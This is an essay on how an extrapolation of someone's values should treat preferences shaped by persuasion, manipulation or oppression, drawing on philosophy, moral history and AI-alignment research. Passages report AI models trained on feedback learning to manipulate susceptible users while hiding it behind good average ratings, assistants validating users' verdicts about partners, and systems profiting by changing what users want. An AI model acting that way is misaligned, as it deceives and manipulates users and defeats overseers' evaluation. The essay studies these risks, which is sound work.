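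The experiments don't capture how real users come back day after day. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, used AI to rate 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for their potential to distort the user's picture of reality, value judgments or actions. Severe potential for each kind of distortion appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Where value judgments were at risk, users typically asked for a verdict ("am I wrong"), often about a partner. The assistant called the partner toxic or narcissistic, and the user seldom argued. Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations at risk of distortion more often than to conversations in general.

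The researchers found signs that people had actually adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and had taken actions out of line with their values in 0.018%. They found no case of a distorted value judgment, but this is weak evidence that none occurred, because their method could detect one only if the user recognized the harm and mentioned it before the conversation ended. A user whose values had really shifted would not see any harm to mention.

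### Influence during the reflection

Extrapolation is itself a long process of persuasion, because it gives people facts, arguments and time, and perhaps advisers or copies of themselves to argue with. A procedure that removed the speaker's influence on Clara and then exposed her to a more persuasive speaker would achieve nothing.

Asking people what they want can change what they want. Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that measuring preferences is always an intervention. One of their examples is the finding that people like a medical treatment better when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, though the odds are identical. Kanwal and Tran want designers to govern how AI systems influence the formation of preferences, instead of assuming that the preferences already existed.

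People's priorities moved even though the models that Rahman and colleagues used didn't take sides, so forbidding advisers to take sides isn't a sufficient safeguard. The change soon faded, but only after the conversation stopped, and an idealized person's adviser might never leave. Suppose that each conversation moves someone 10 points on a 100-point scale and that 40% of the shift survives until the next conversation, a month later. If the shifts simply add up, the total settles at 10 ÷ (1 − 0.4), or about 17 points. If the adviser calls every day and 90% survives until the next call, the total settles at 10 ÷ (1 − 0.9), or 100 points, which is the whole scale. Real shifts probably don't add up so neatly, but an influence that is harmless over an afternoon could completely determine a person's priorities if it continued for a thousand years.

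The order of the arguments may matter too. A Clara who hears about slaughterhouses first might reach a different conclusion from a Clara who first hears about the shepherds who would lose their living. Ten arguments have 3,628,800 possible orders, and the procedure can try a large sample of them. If nearly all of the Claras end up agreeing, the order made little difference. If they don't, their disagreement counts as spread, and the result should be given less weight.

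Copies raise a further problem because they all have the same weak spots. Suppose ten copies of Clara each think for a thousand years, and each copy has a one in 10,000 chance per year of finding a bad idea that captures her mind. The chance that at least one copy finds such an idea is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. If the copies talk freely, the idea may then capture all ten. If they work apart and compare notes at the end, it will probably have captured only one or two, and the others can ask what happened to them. Yudkowsky has good reasons for not wanting people to reflect alone in a padded cell, so a sensible compromise is to have several groups whose members talk only among themselves.

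Perhaps the most important rule is that no adviser in an extrapolation should choose its replies by whether the person will agree, even for a good cause. This rules out the method in one of Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, where a model wrote at least twelve possible replies at every turn and a second model picked the one it predicted would change the person's mind the most. An adviser could still predict whether Clara will *understand* a reply, since otherwise it couldn't explain anything. The rule fits Gorin's point about people who use good arguments without caring whether the arguments are good. It won't remove unintended influence of the kind that Rahman and colleagues found, so the procedure would still need to try different advisers and compare the results.

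The rule doesn't settle whether the altruist should read the novel. Leaving it out would shield his values from a challenge, but he can't just rely on his later verdict, because by then he will be an egoist who is glad he read it. The procedure could tell him beforehand what the novel argues and how it affects people, and let him decide whether to read it. It could also extrapolate him both with and without the novel, and give the version who reads it an equally powerful novel about someone who lives for others. If that version returns to altruism, the first novel had changed him mostly because nothing countered it. If the two versions still disagree, the extrapolation shouldn't treat either of them as the real one.

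Clara should get the same treatment. The procedure could have her listen to a sheep farmer who is as eloquent as the original speaker and has as many facts and as much time, with someone to correct both speakers. If she still objects to eating lamb after that, the original speaker's charm no longer explains her objection well, unless he changed which speakers she finds charming that night.

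## Is it enough that the person would keep the value after learning its history?

Once Clara has heard the sheep farmer and knows how the first speaker worked on her, the simplest course is to let her decide. If she still objects to eating lamb, her objection counts. Much of the appeal of this endorsement test is that nobody else has to judge which influences were bad. The philosopher Richard Brandt developed a similar test in detail, for desires and aversions in general, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979).

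### Desires that survive the facts

Brandt called his procedure "cognitive psychotherapy", though it needs no therapist. A person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible, at moments when they can make a difference. Brandt counts a desire as irrational if it would fade under this treatment, and rational otherwise. Sennett explains in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires* that Brandt borrowed the idea from real therapies but kept only the parts that work through information. The procedure can't rely on anyone's prestige, evaluative language, rewards or punishments, or induced states such as relaxation, because Brandt thought any of these could introduce values.

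Clara's speaker would therefore be a poor choice to run her sessions, and nobody would be allowed to tell her that factory farming is cruel. She would watch what happens on farms, learn what shepherds earn, and review how the speaker staged his evening. She would do this many times, including on Sundays when roast lamb is served.

Brandt described four ways in which desires commonly go wrong. Piper, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, illustrates them:

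- **False beliefs.** Someone wants to become a stockbroker because she thinks her parents want lifelong financial security for her, when they care more about whether she is happy.
- **Artificial arousal in the transmission of culture.** Someone dislikes a low-prestige occupation that he might find satisfying if he tried it. Misleading advertising can have the same effect.
- **Untypical examples.** A dog once bit someone, who now expects all dogs to bite.
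- **Early deprivation.** A poor childhood leaves someone with a drive to accumulate wealth, or a neglected one with a drive for recognition.

Brandt objects to artificially aroused desires because they don't come from experience of the thing itself, not because they come from other people. Ben's objection to meat looks like such a case, since his friends passed it on to him. Applied crudely, Brandt's criterion favours appetites over moral commitments. Ben's liking for bacon rests on experience, because he has eaten plenty of it, but eating more would not teach him that eating pigs is wrong. A day on a pig farm might, so a fair version of the test would have to include that experience.

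### Stubborn desires and fragile ones

Brandt noticed that some desires would resist any amount of information because people learned them so firmly when they were young. He accepted that these desires are rational by his definition. Sennett thinks he shouldn't have, because on this account a man who eats compulsively while fully aware of the dangers has a rational desire, and so does an alcoholic who keeps drinking after losing his family and his job.

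The consequence is worse for values that came from social influence, because a value instilled by thorough indoctrination would be more likely to pass the test than one picked up from a casual remark. Ernest, the minister who opposed votes for women, might pass easily. Sennett suggests dividing desires into three classes instead: rational desires, which information would create or strengthen; irrational desires, which it would weaken; and non-rational desires, which it would not affect. This is an improvement because it separates desires that facts support from those that facts don't affect. But people's love for their children may well be in the non-rational class along with Ernest's prejudice, so an extrapolation can't discount everything in that class.

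Harmless desires can fail this test. Hubin (1991), in *Irrational Desires*, imagines someone who would like tripe for dinner but would lose the desire if he kept vividly picturing where tripe comes from. He also imagines someone who wants to spend her life with a partner, but would not want to if she learned every thought the partner has ever had. She will never learn all this, so it is hard to see why the effect of learning it should count against the relationship. These desires might fail the test only because he is squeamish and she is insecure.

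Hubin concludes that the test is whether a desire *should* survive the facts, not whether it *would*. He contrasts these cases with an investor who wants shares in a company that is about to crash. She should lose that desire when she learns this, because she wanted the shares only to make money, whereas a desire for tripe doesn't rest on a mistake about how to get something else.

Clara's objection could fail the test for an equally bad reason. Repetition dulls people's reactions as well as informing them, and by the fortieth slaughterhouse film she might feel nothing. The objection could also pass for a bad reason, if the films merely spoiled her appetite.

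Brandt knew that his test might count too many desires as irrational. Almost any learned liking might weaken if someone kept reminding herself how it began. Brandt's own examples, as given in *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, a chapter of Piper's book, include a liking for Christmas carols and affection for one's mother. He therefore counted a desire as irrational only to the extent that repeated reflection *would actually* diminish it. Piper objects that this is still a claim about an imagined situation, so it draws no real distinction. That objection seems too quick, because there is a real difference between a wine glass that would break if dropped and a rubber ball that someone can merely imagine breaking. Piper more plausibly doubts that the desires Brandt considers mistaken would in fact fade. For example, a rich woman who remembers her poor childhood may congratulate herself and go on wanting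 money.

J. David Velleman raised a further problem in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (1988). People can represent the same fact vividly in many ways, which move them differently. Clara could learn of a lamb's death from a film, a shepherd's account of his working day, or one line in a table of statistics. All three could be accurate, and requiring vividness doesn't settle which of the first two to use. Whoever prepares the material then has some of the power that the test was supposed to take away from the speaker. Sennett similarly objects that vividness, repetition and good timing aren't information, so Brandt allowed some non-informational influences while excluding others without much argument.

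Some of these problems come from counting any desire that lasts. Piper distinguishes two readings of the test: a "democratic" one, on which a desire qualifies if it survives for any reason, and an "elite" one, on which it qualifies only if it survives because the person recognizes that it is rational. Piper thinks Brandt chose the democratic reading and considers this unfortunate. The elite reading would resolve the cases of Ernest, the tripe and the fortieth film. But it requires a standard for recognizing rational desires that doesn't depend on the procedure's result. Enoch's objection to idealization was that people who think the procedure makes values right have no such standard.

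Hubin doesn't offer one either. He thinks a basic desire, one a person doesn't hold as a means to anything else, gives her some reason to act, however it arose. One of his examples is a woman who has so often enjoyed a cool drink after turning on a tap that she now wants to turn on taps for its own sake. Ben's concern for animals might have begun as a wish for approval and become basic in the same way. Shope (1978), in *Rawls, Brandt, and the Definition of Rational Desires*, complains that Brandt ignores how a desire, like a belief, can gain better grounds than it started with.

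### Would she have resisted?

Someone can be glad to have a value and appalled at how she got it. A concert pianist might love music and also think that her father should never have locked her in the practice room. Brandt's test concerns only whether her love of music would last. John Christman's test, in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), concerns how the desire developed. A person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she didn't resist its development while attending to it, or wouldn't have resisted had she attended. Her reflection must also be minimally rational and free of self-deception, and her lack of resistance can't be due to anything that inhibits reflection.

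Betty fails this test because she would have resisted if she had noticed at the time that she was warming to the cause to impress Beatrice. It is harder to say whether Clara passes. She was paying attention to the speech, though perhaps not to the lighting or the pauses. If someone had whispered an explanation of each trick as the speaker used it, she might have walked out, or she might have shrugged and said that every speaker tries to hold an audience.

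Childhood causes more trouble for the test, because small children resist much of a good upbringing but resist their parents' prejudices very little. Requiring adequate reflection doesn't help much, since a two-year-old can't reflect adequately in either case. In *The Politics of Persons* (2009), Christman shifted the emphasis to whether the person would feel alienated from the value if she now reflected on how it came about. The pianist can then keep her love of music, since she disowns her father's methods and not the music. But this also brings the test closer to Brandt's, because it again relies on how the later self reacts.

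L. W. Sumner included a similar requirement in his theory of what makes a life go well, in *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996). He identifies welfare with authentic happiness, so a person's satisfaction with her life must be informed and autonomous. It is informed if learning more wouldn't change it, and autonomous if it reflects her own values rather than ones instilled by indoctrination or manipulation. Suppose a woman is happy for years with a partner who is secretly unfaithful. When she finds out, she might think those years were worthless, or that they were good years anyway, and Sumner lets her decide how much the deception matters. He would also accept what people say about their own satisfaction unless there is evidence that it isn't authentic. This puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to discount Clara's commitment, which seems right, since otherwise every convert would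 have to prove that her commitment is authentic.

### Endorsing what oppression taught

Presuming that people are right about their own values is most troubling when they have learned to accept bad treatment. In Aesop's fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. Jon Elster used the fable in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to describe adaptive preferences, which adjust to what is available without the person noticing. He distinguished this unnoticed adjustment from that of people who deliberately train themselves to want what they can have, as a Stoic might.

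In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum describes a real woman, Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in Kerala, in southern India. Only men could move on to better-paid and less exhausting work there. Jayamma didn't protest, and seemed to regard this as the way things were.

An extrapolation could tell Jayamma how she came to expect so little, and who profited from it. She might accept all of this and reply that there is no point in wanting a job she can't have. If her preference protects her from frustration, the information may not change it, because wanting more would still frustrate her. Offering her the better job would test the preference much more strongly than telling her why nobody had offered it. The idealized conditions may therefore have to include new options as well as new facts.

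Nussbaum's solution is a list of central human capabilities, such as bodily health and control over one's surroundings, that everyone should have whether or not they ask for them. She wants to secure opportunities rather than force people to use them, so a monk who fasts differs from a man who has no food. The list protects Jayamma, but it relies on an outside judgment about what is good for her, which the endorsement test was meant to avoid.

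Serene Khader, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), tries to give the person more say. She is concerned with preferences that conflict with people's basic flourishing, that they formed in conditions bad for flourishing, and that we would expect them to give up in better conditions. The reference to flourishing is essential, because a preference can depend on conditions without being suspect. Norwegians would stop wanting thick coats if they moved somewhere hot, but that is no reason to discount their wanting coats in Norway.

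Khader also warns against assuming that such people can't think for themselves. A woman who eats last and least may do so to keep the goodwill of relatives whose support she needs. If she would gladly eat with everyone else once she could do so without losing that goodwill, her preference for eating last is conditional, like Ben's wish to fit in, and isn't one of her values.

Other women in her position might sincerely think that a good wife eats last. An extrapolation can model what they would think after seeing households that live differently and spending years in one. But if they would still approve of eating last, the extrapolation must either keep that value or use someone else's standard to discount it.

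### Approval is cheap

Mele's brainwashed philosopher, Beth, would approve of what the brainwashers did to her, believing she would otherwise have wasted her evenings on other interests. Her approval would follow from the values they gave her and an accurate account of how she got them, so it wouldn't require confusion or fear.

This test is far too easy to pass, because people who hold a value strongly enough will tend to approve of whatever process gave it to them. A procedure that made people devoted to paperclips could also leave them grateful for the change. A rule that accepted every process people approve of afterward would therefore accept very different processes, most of which would have little to do with what they cared about beforehand.

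The test still has some use, but how much depends on who did the influencing. Suppose that half the values in some group came from clumsy manipulation, and that only 40% of those would survive an honest account of their origin, compared with 90% of the rest. If a value survives, the chance that it came from manipulation falls from 50% to about 31%. If it doesn't, the chance rises to about 86%. Now suppose that the manipulators were skilled and made sure that 95% of the values they instilled would survive. The chance that a value came from manipulation then rises slightly, to 51%, if it survives, and falls to 33% if it doesn't. So the test works worst against someone who designed the value to pass it, but it works well on Betty, because Beatrice wasn't even trying to influence her.

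We could ask an idealized Beth instead of relying on what Beth says now, but we would then need to know how to idealize her. Using the procedure that an idealized Beth would choose is circular, like choosing a voting rule by holding a vote under the best voting rule. Using Beth's present opinions about good reflection avoids this circularity, but we would then use those opinions to judge all her other attitudes without judging the opinions themselves, which the brainwashers may have instilled.

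Outsiders could specify a procedure for Beth's reflection, but it would have no obvious end, because each stage could contain a mistake that a further stage would catch. They might have ten copies of Beth think for a thousand years and accept a step in their reasoning only if ten more copies approve it after thinking for a thousand years themselves. Someone could still ask for a hundred copies, or for another team to check the second group's work.

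The regress undermines the claim that some idealized self settles what a person *really* values, since another stopping point might have produced a different self. Extrapolation can still be useful, just as a court of appeal can reach better judgments than a magistrate even though appeals have to stop somewhere. If every procedure led to the same values, the choice among them would hardly matter. But a million copies of Beth, all starting from the values the dean paid brainwashers to instill, may agree only because the brainwashing was thorough.

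It isn't safe to defer to a person's wishes about her own desires either. A woman who wants a colleague to fail may wish she didn't, and most people would favor the wish over the desire. A woman who grew up being told that ambition is ugly may want to run a company and wish she didn't. Both women wish they lacked a desire they have, but in the second case the wish seems to be what needs correcting.

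People also learned the standards they bring to the test. Betty would reject her feelings because she thinks it embarrassing to take up a cause for a friend's sake. In a community that prized loyalty above independence, a woman with the same history might be proud of it, because she would see standing by Beatrice as a good reason to take up the cause. The test would then discount Betty's commitment and count the other woman's, although the social influence on both was identical, because Betty had learned to look down on social influence.

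This doesn't make the test arbitrary for them. Betty's dislike of following the crowd is as much hers as anything else is, and she can examine it by asking when independence is worth having. But a procedure can't present her verdict as free of social influence.

### Which self should judge?

If an AI assistant can change its user's preferences, it matters in practice which of her preferences are used to judge its actions. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) formalize this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Let *R*(*θ*, *a*) be the score that a person in state of mind *θ* gives to an action *a*. The assistant's actions can change *θ*, and therefore how she scores its later actions. They call the situation "normatively ambiguous" if no course of action is best according to every state of mind she could reach. Someone then has to decide which state of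 mind's scores to use.

In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. (This Bob is unrelated to the one with the Christian upbringing.) He doesn't want to see them and scores the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores each further exposure at +100. If leaving him alone scores zero, a system that adds up the scores he gives at the time of each exposure breaks even after two exposures and gains from the third onwards. A system that counts only the final Bob's opinion gains from a single exposure.

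Letting the original Bob judge prevents this, but only if he started out uninfluenced. If he was already a conspiracy theorist, a system that serves the original Bob will keep him one, and will pull him back if he starts to have doubts. Deferring to the earlier self also gives a bad result in an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Derek Parfit. A man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, but he will hate it once he is one. An assistant that served the earlier Derek would push him into poetry and keep him there.

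Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, each of which gives authority to a different self or combination of selves:

| Objective | Who judges | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment, as she then is | The system may gain by making her easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end, looking back | Her earlier objections don't count |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | It may prevent her from changing her mind, or make her later self miserable |
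| Natural shifts reward | The selves she would have become without the system | It gives up on improving how she would have developed |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, with no influence on how she develops | The system may be able to do almost nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person now, for one step only | Tricks that work immediately, such as clickbait, still pay |
| Privileged reward | One chosen version of the person | Someone has to choose the version |
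| ParetoUD | Every version she could reach, each with a veto | Inaction may be the only option left |

They list CEV under privileged reward, so the formal comparison again raises the question of what entitles the extrapolated self to judge. Choosing that self as the judge doesn't even guarantee that the person will stay close to it, because the actions it recommends may change the person into someone else, as poetry changes Derek.

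Their own proposal, ParetoUD, accepts a plan only if every self the person could become thinks it at least as good as having no system. From the plans that pass, the system picks one that it couldn't improve for one self without making it worse for another. This is the most cautious way of consulting both the earlier self and the later one. But it gives a veto to any self that some influence could produce, including one that nobody would want to create. In Bob's case, the original Bob and the conspiracy theorist together rule out everything except inaction.

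Carroll and colleagues' examples are deliberately simple and show only that each objective can fail. An experiment soon gave some support to the worry about approval. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and others trained language models on feedback from simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate users who were susceptible to it. Even when only 2% of the users were susceptible, the models could learn to identify them and behave well with everyone else. A high average rating would have hidden this, so a designer who relies on users' later approval needs to check how the models treated the susceptible users.

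### Betty and Clara before each judge

With full information, the earlier and later Betty would agree that her passion for the cause should count for little. She had no strong feelings about it before she met Beatrice, and the later Betty rejects the feelings once she knows where they came from. Either might still decide that the cause is worth a small donation. Only the later Betty who doesn't know her own motives would keep the commitment at full strength.

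The earlier Clara would eat the lamb, but she had never thought about farms, so it is fairer to have people unconnected to the speaker inform her about them first. If she then objects to eating lamb, the speaker only hastened a change she could have made without him, and the objection should count. If she doesn't, he may have corrupted her standards, or he may have shown her something that a plain account of the facts leaves out. Neither the earlier nor the later Clara can tell which, because each would judge the change in her standards by the standards she holds at the time.

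Giving both Claras a say seems like a reasonable compromise. Suppose an AI assistant is arranging Sunday dinner and can order lamb, order lentils, or leave Clara to find something herself, which scores 0. The earlier Clara scores lamb at 6 and lentils at 2, so she would choose lamb. The later Clara still likes the taste of lamb, but her objection subtracts 10, so she scores lamb at −4 and would choose lentils, which she still scores at 2. If each can veto any option she scores below 0, the later Clara vetoes lamb and the assistant orders lentils, which both score above 0.

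Suppose the family has a standing order with the butcher, so lamb arrives unless the assistant cancels it. The earlier Clara now gives doing nothing a 6 and lentils only a 2, so she vetoes the lentils and the lamb arrives. Neither version of Clara has changed her mind, and nobody has learned anything new about the speaker.

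## What would a filter have done to past changes in moral opinion?

Nobody can yet say whether later generations will agree with Clara about lamb, but most people now agree about some older changes in moral opinion, so those changes are a rough test of the wholesale filter. Suppose someone had deleted everything that people living in 1792, 1850 or 1938 had taken from others, and then extrapolated their remaining values. The filter would have failed if it had deleted convictions that nearly everyone now shares or kept ones that nearly everyone now condemns.

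### Sugar, petitions and a bladder of red juice

In 1738 a Quaker called Benjamin Lay stood up at a meeting in Burlington, New Jersey, and ran a sword through a hollowed-out book containing a bladder of red juice, which spattered the people sitting near him. He wanted to show Quaker slaveholders what they were doing. His fellow Quakers disowned him, but twenty years later the Philadelphia Yearly Meeting began to discipline members who bought or sold slaves, and in 1776 it decided to expel those who kept them. A Quaker who freed his slaves that year may have thought slavery wrong, or he may have wanted to keep his church and his friends, and probably many had both motives.

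Arguments against slavery long predated the British campaign to abolish it. Cambridge Papers' *The abolition of the slave trade* quotes the seventeenth-century minister Richard Baxter, who called slave traders "fitter to be called devils than Christians", and notes that Samuel Sewall published America's first antislavery tract in 1700. Most Christians still accepted slavery as a fact of life. British opinion didn't shift until the late 1780s, but then it shifted quickly. HistPhil's *New Works in the Field* (2023) describes a great many pamphlets, poems, sermons and images, and local societies that sent Parliament large numbers of petitions. In 1792 about 390,000 people signed petitions, and some 300,000 are thought to have given up sugar from slave plantations. Parliament abolished the slave trade in 1807 and slavery in most of the empire in 1833.

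A Manchester shopkeeper might have stopped buying sugar in 1792 because her chapel had. A filter would delete her objection to slavery and might leave her liking for sweet tea, much as it left Ana's taste for lamb. But it would also delete what her neighbours had taught her about Africans and the sanctity of property. If she then learned during the extrapolation what happened on the slave ships, she would quite likely object again, but she could have learned that without the filter.

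Her objection would also do badly on the rerun test. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, the historian Christopher Leslie Brown traces the timing of the British movement to the American Revolution and its aftermath, which brought together people who might otherwise never have taken up the cause. An account of his views by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours adds that a lasting campaign against slavery began only once in history. If abolition had been inevitable, we would expect several independent attempts. This is good evidence that the movement depended on luck, but much weaker evidence that the objection itself did, because enslaved people resisted slavery in many times and places, with or without an organised campaign.

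The 1833 vote is also an imperfect measure of British opinion. According to the University of South Wales' *Cardinal Newman*, slavery ended because political crises split the Tory coalition that had protected it, and because resistance in the Caribbean convinced legislators that slavery could not last. Some of them may have voted for abolition without changing their values.

### How duelling became ridiculous

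Appiah (2012), in *The Life of Honor*, a lecture on his book *The Honor Code*, argues that honour succeeded where argument had failed. Everyone knew the case against duelling. The Catholic Church had condemned it in 1563, it was illegal, and a duel's result had nothing to do with who was in the wrong. British gentlemen kept duelling for centuries anyway, because a man who refused a proper challenge lost his standing.

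In Appiah's account, duelling lost its prestige as men of lower rank took it up and people began to laugh at it. Francis Bacon had already expected in 1614 that men of birth would give up the practice once it spread to "barbers surgeons and butchers". In 1859 the politician Richard Cobden recalled that the upper classes found duelling infamous after some linen drapers' assistants took it up. When two members of Parliament fought in 1852, *The Times* made fun of them because they and their seconds had to share the only cab at the station.

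A gentleman who gave up duelling because shop assistants had taken it up was simply following fashion. He had learned nothing about why it is wrong to kill people over insults. But hardly anyone would want to restore his earlier attitude, which was just as much a product of his circle. According to New Humanist's review of the book, Appiah dismisses economic explanations of abolition too readily, and religious arguments were central to both sides in all three of the historical disputes he discusses. So arguments may have mattered more than he allows, and could have left many gentlemen privately uneasy about duelling long before it was safe to say so.

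### Foot-binding and the marriage market

For about a thousand years Chinese families bent their daughters' toes under the foot and bound them tightly, usually starting between the ages of six and eight. Critics objected to the pain within a couple of centuries, and imperial bans in 1665 and 1847 failed. In explaining why the custom ended, Appiah emphasises national shame. In the 1890s the reformer Kang Youwei told the emperor that foot-binding made China a laughing-stock among foreigners.

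Mackie (1996), in *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation*, offers a different explanation. Parents bound their daughters' feet so that they could marry, and no family could safely stop alone. Reformers therefore formed societies whose members pledged not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. Members' daughters could then marry other members' sons.

In an invented example with a hundred families, binding a daughter's feet has a value of 0 when every other family does it.

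- Leaving her feet natural is worth −4 if nobody else does, and 1 more for every ten families that join.
- Binding is worth 0.2 more for every ten families that stop, because bound feet become a rarer distinction.

Forty families that pledge together are as well off as before (−4 + 4 = 0), and each recruit makes them better off. Outsiders still do better by binding until fifty families have stopped, when both choices are worth 1. Suppose the members' campaign then convinces everyone that natural feet are worth 1 more than they thought and bound feet 1 less. The tipping point falls from fifty families to twenty-five. Forty families have already stopped, so the rest stop too.

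This fits the speed of the change. Mackie reports that in Tinghsien, a conservative rural area south of Peking, 99% of women had bound feet in 1889, 94% in 1899 and none in 1919. But he also reports an objection from the anthropologist Hill Gates, whose respondents almost never remembered hearing propaganda against the custom. She found more foot-binding where girls could do the available work with bound feet, such as making textiles at home, which suggests that economic change mattered too. The pledge does seem to work elsewhere. Mackie later learned that villages in Senegal, after periods of deliberation, had reinvented it to end female genital cutting without having heard of his theory.

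Many parents who bound their daughters' feet wanted to do so only if other families did, and may have hated doing it. Extrapolating what they would choose together would have revealed this. A filter on social influence would have removed the reformers' shame about foreign opinion, and might have prevented the reform.

### Schooled to hate

In the examples so far, social influence spread opinions that most people now welcome, but it has also spread hatred. Voigtländer and Voth (2015), in *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany*, used surveys from 1996 and 2006 covering 5,300 people in 264 towns and cities. They counted someone as a committed anti-Semite if they gave one of the two most hostile answers to each of three questions, including whether Jews have too much influence in the world. About 4% of all respondents met this definition, compared with about 10% of those born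 in the 1930s. After controlling for education and other characteristics, the 1930s group was 5.8 percentage points more likely to meet it than everyone else, whose rate was 3.6%.

Comparing age groups separates Nazi influence from prejudice shared by Germans of all ages, but it doesn't separate schooling from everything else that happened to those children, including bombing and defeat. So Voigtländer and Voth also measured opinion from before the Nazis existed, using each district's vote for anti-Semitic parties between 1890 and 1912. Where that vote was ten percentage points higher, their estimates imply that the share of committed anti-Semites was about 4.4 points higher among people born in the 1930s, but only about 0.4 points higher among others. Bombing would not obviously have this effect. Nazi teaching apparently worked best on children from districts where anti-Semitism was already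 more common.

The numbers of radio subscribers, cinema seats and party members in a town did not predict the extra hatred. Voigtländer and Voth therefore attribute most of it to schools and the Hitler Youth. They infer this partly by elimination, because schools and the Hitler Youth reached every town, leaving no unexposed group for comparison.

Radio did sway adults. In *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015) studied two sudden changes in what German radio broadcast. It was apolitical until 1929, then favoured the democratic government and gave the Nazis almost no airtime. Hitler took it over when he became chancellor in January 1933. The researchers used the position and power of the transmitters and the terrain to calculate how well each district could receive the signal. They compared the same districts across elections, which removes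 the effect of any lasting differences in opinion between them.

"Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany" estimates that without radio the Nazis would have won 22.3% of the vote in 1930 instead of 18.2%. It also estimates that radio added 2.9 points to their vote in March 1933, after five weeks of Nazi broadcasts. If districts with good reception had simply supported Hitler less, the effect would not have reversed when the broadcasts became pro-Nazi.

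Later in the 1930s, Nazi radio on average increased deportations of Jews and anti-Semitic letters to the newspaper *Der Stürmer*, but it reduced both in places with little history of anti-Semitism. One of the measures Adena and colleagues used for that history was whether a town had attacked its Jews during the Black Death. The reductions are hard to explain if people only learned from the radio what they could get away with, so the broadcasts must have changed some minds, in one direction or the other.

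A filter would have correctly removed the beliefs that teachers drilled into children in the 1930s, but it would also have removed any opposition to Hitler that the democratic broadcasts had produced.

### A two-by-two test

Argument has also changed moral opinion both for better and for worse. Cesare Beccaria's *On Crimes and Punishments* (1764) persuaded many educated Europeans that courts should not torture suspects. A century and a half later, eugenicists used textbooks, statistics and lectures to persuade educated Americans that the state should sterilize people it considered unfit, and American states then sterilized more than 60,000 people.

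| How the opinion mainly spread | Now widely approved | Now widely condemned |
|---|---|---|
| Argument | Ending judicial torture | Compulsory sterilization |
| Social influence | Abolition; ending duelling and foot-binding | Anti-Semitism under the Nazis |

Both rows contain successes and disasters, so a filter that looked only at an opinion's origin would have misjudged some of them. The division between the rows is also approximate. The historian John Langbein argues that torture declined mainly because new rules of proof let courts convict without a confession. Eugenics spread through fashion as well as argument, and abolitionists offered plenty of arguments.

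A few famous cases can't show how often argument and influence each improve moral opinion. Suppose that 80 of every 100 opinions spread by argument were improvements, and 60 of every 100 spread by influence. That would justify some discount for influence when nothing else was known about an opinion. But a filter that removed every opinion spread by influence would lose 60 improvements for every 40 mistakes it removed.

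### Who was allowed to object?

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson uses the history of abolition to look for better signs of a sound moral view than where it came from. In the Prindle Institute for Ethics' *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), she argues that careful thought by powerful people is a poor way of finding out what everyone can accept. The philosopher Condorcet thought that women should have equal rights immediately. But although he thought slavery violated people's rights, he proposed to phase it out over decades so that the owners wouldn't face ruin. He was reasoning for himself, so a filter for social influence would have discounted his views very little.

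Slaveholders claimed in many books that their slaves were better off than workers in the North. Anderson replies that slaves kept escaping north, while free workers didn't go south asking to be enslaved. She counts escape, tool-breaking, petitions and boycotts as part of moral inquiry because they make it hard for the powerful to keep believing that everyone accepts the rules. She compares these methods to blinding in a medical trial, which makes a result more reliable without guaranteeing it. Anderson (2014), in *The Quest for Free Labor*, adds that people are more likely to correct a shared bias if everyone affected can help design and interpret new ways of living.

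The number of people who oppose an arrangement is not enough on its own to discredit it, though Anderson sometimes comes close to suggesting that it is. She says that when hundreds of thousands of people organise against slavery, this is very strong evidence that people can't all accept it. But in 1881, as Voigtländer and Voth mention, 265,000 Germans signed a petition asking Bismarck to restrict Jewish immigration and revoke Jews' equal rights. The British petitioners against slavery wanted to end an arrangement that its victims were risking their lives to escape, while the German petitioners wanted to impose one on people who had every reason to refuse it.

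So testimony from those harmed looks like a better sign than mass support. Its absence also flags a case in the top row of the table. In *Buck v. Bell*, the United States Supreme Court upheld sterilization in 1927. Carrie Buck's own lawyer was close to the institution that wanted to sterilize her, and he barely defended her. The eugenicists had arguments, but hardly anybody heard from the people who would be sterilized.

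Many of the other cases differ in whether people could openly criticize a cause and freely leave it. Defenders of the slave trade could publish in London and speak in Parliament, and anyone could drop out of the sugar boycott. By contrast, from 1836 to 1844 the US House of Representatives set aside antislavery petitions without discussing them. The Nazis closed independent newspapers, made the Hitler Youth compulsory and prosecuted people for listening to foreign radio.

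Punishment of dissent is a less reliable sign. Quakers expelled members who kept slaves, and people mocked gentlemen who still wanted to duel. Germany today punishes Holocaust denial. The important questions seem to be whether people can still find out what the dissenters would say, and how severely they would be punished for agreeing. An expelled Quaker could join another church and keep his property, whereas a German who passed on news from London during the Second World War could be executed.

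In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell argue that humans evolved a flexible moral psychology, which tends to exclude outsiders when people see signs of danger, such as disease or competition for resources, and can become more inclusive when life is safe. Demagogues exploit this by inventing dangers. Nazi propaganda presented Jews as parasites and conspirators, whereas abolitionists accurately described what was happening on plantations. If Buchanan and Powell are right, it is especially important for an extrapolation to correct false beliefs about threats, which it could do regardless of who taught them.

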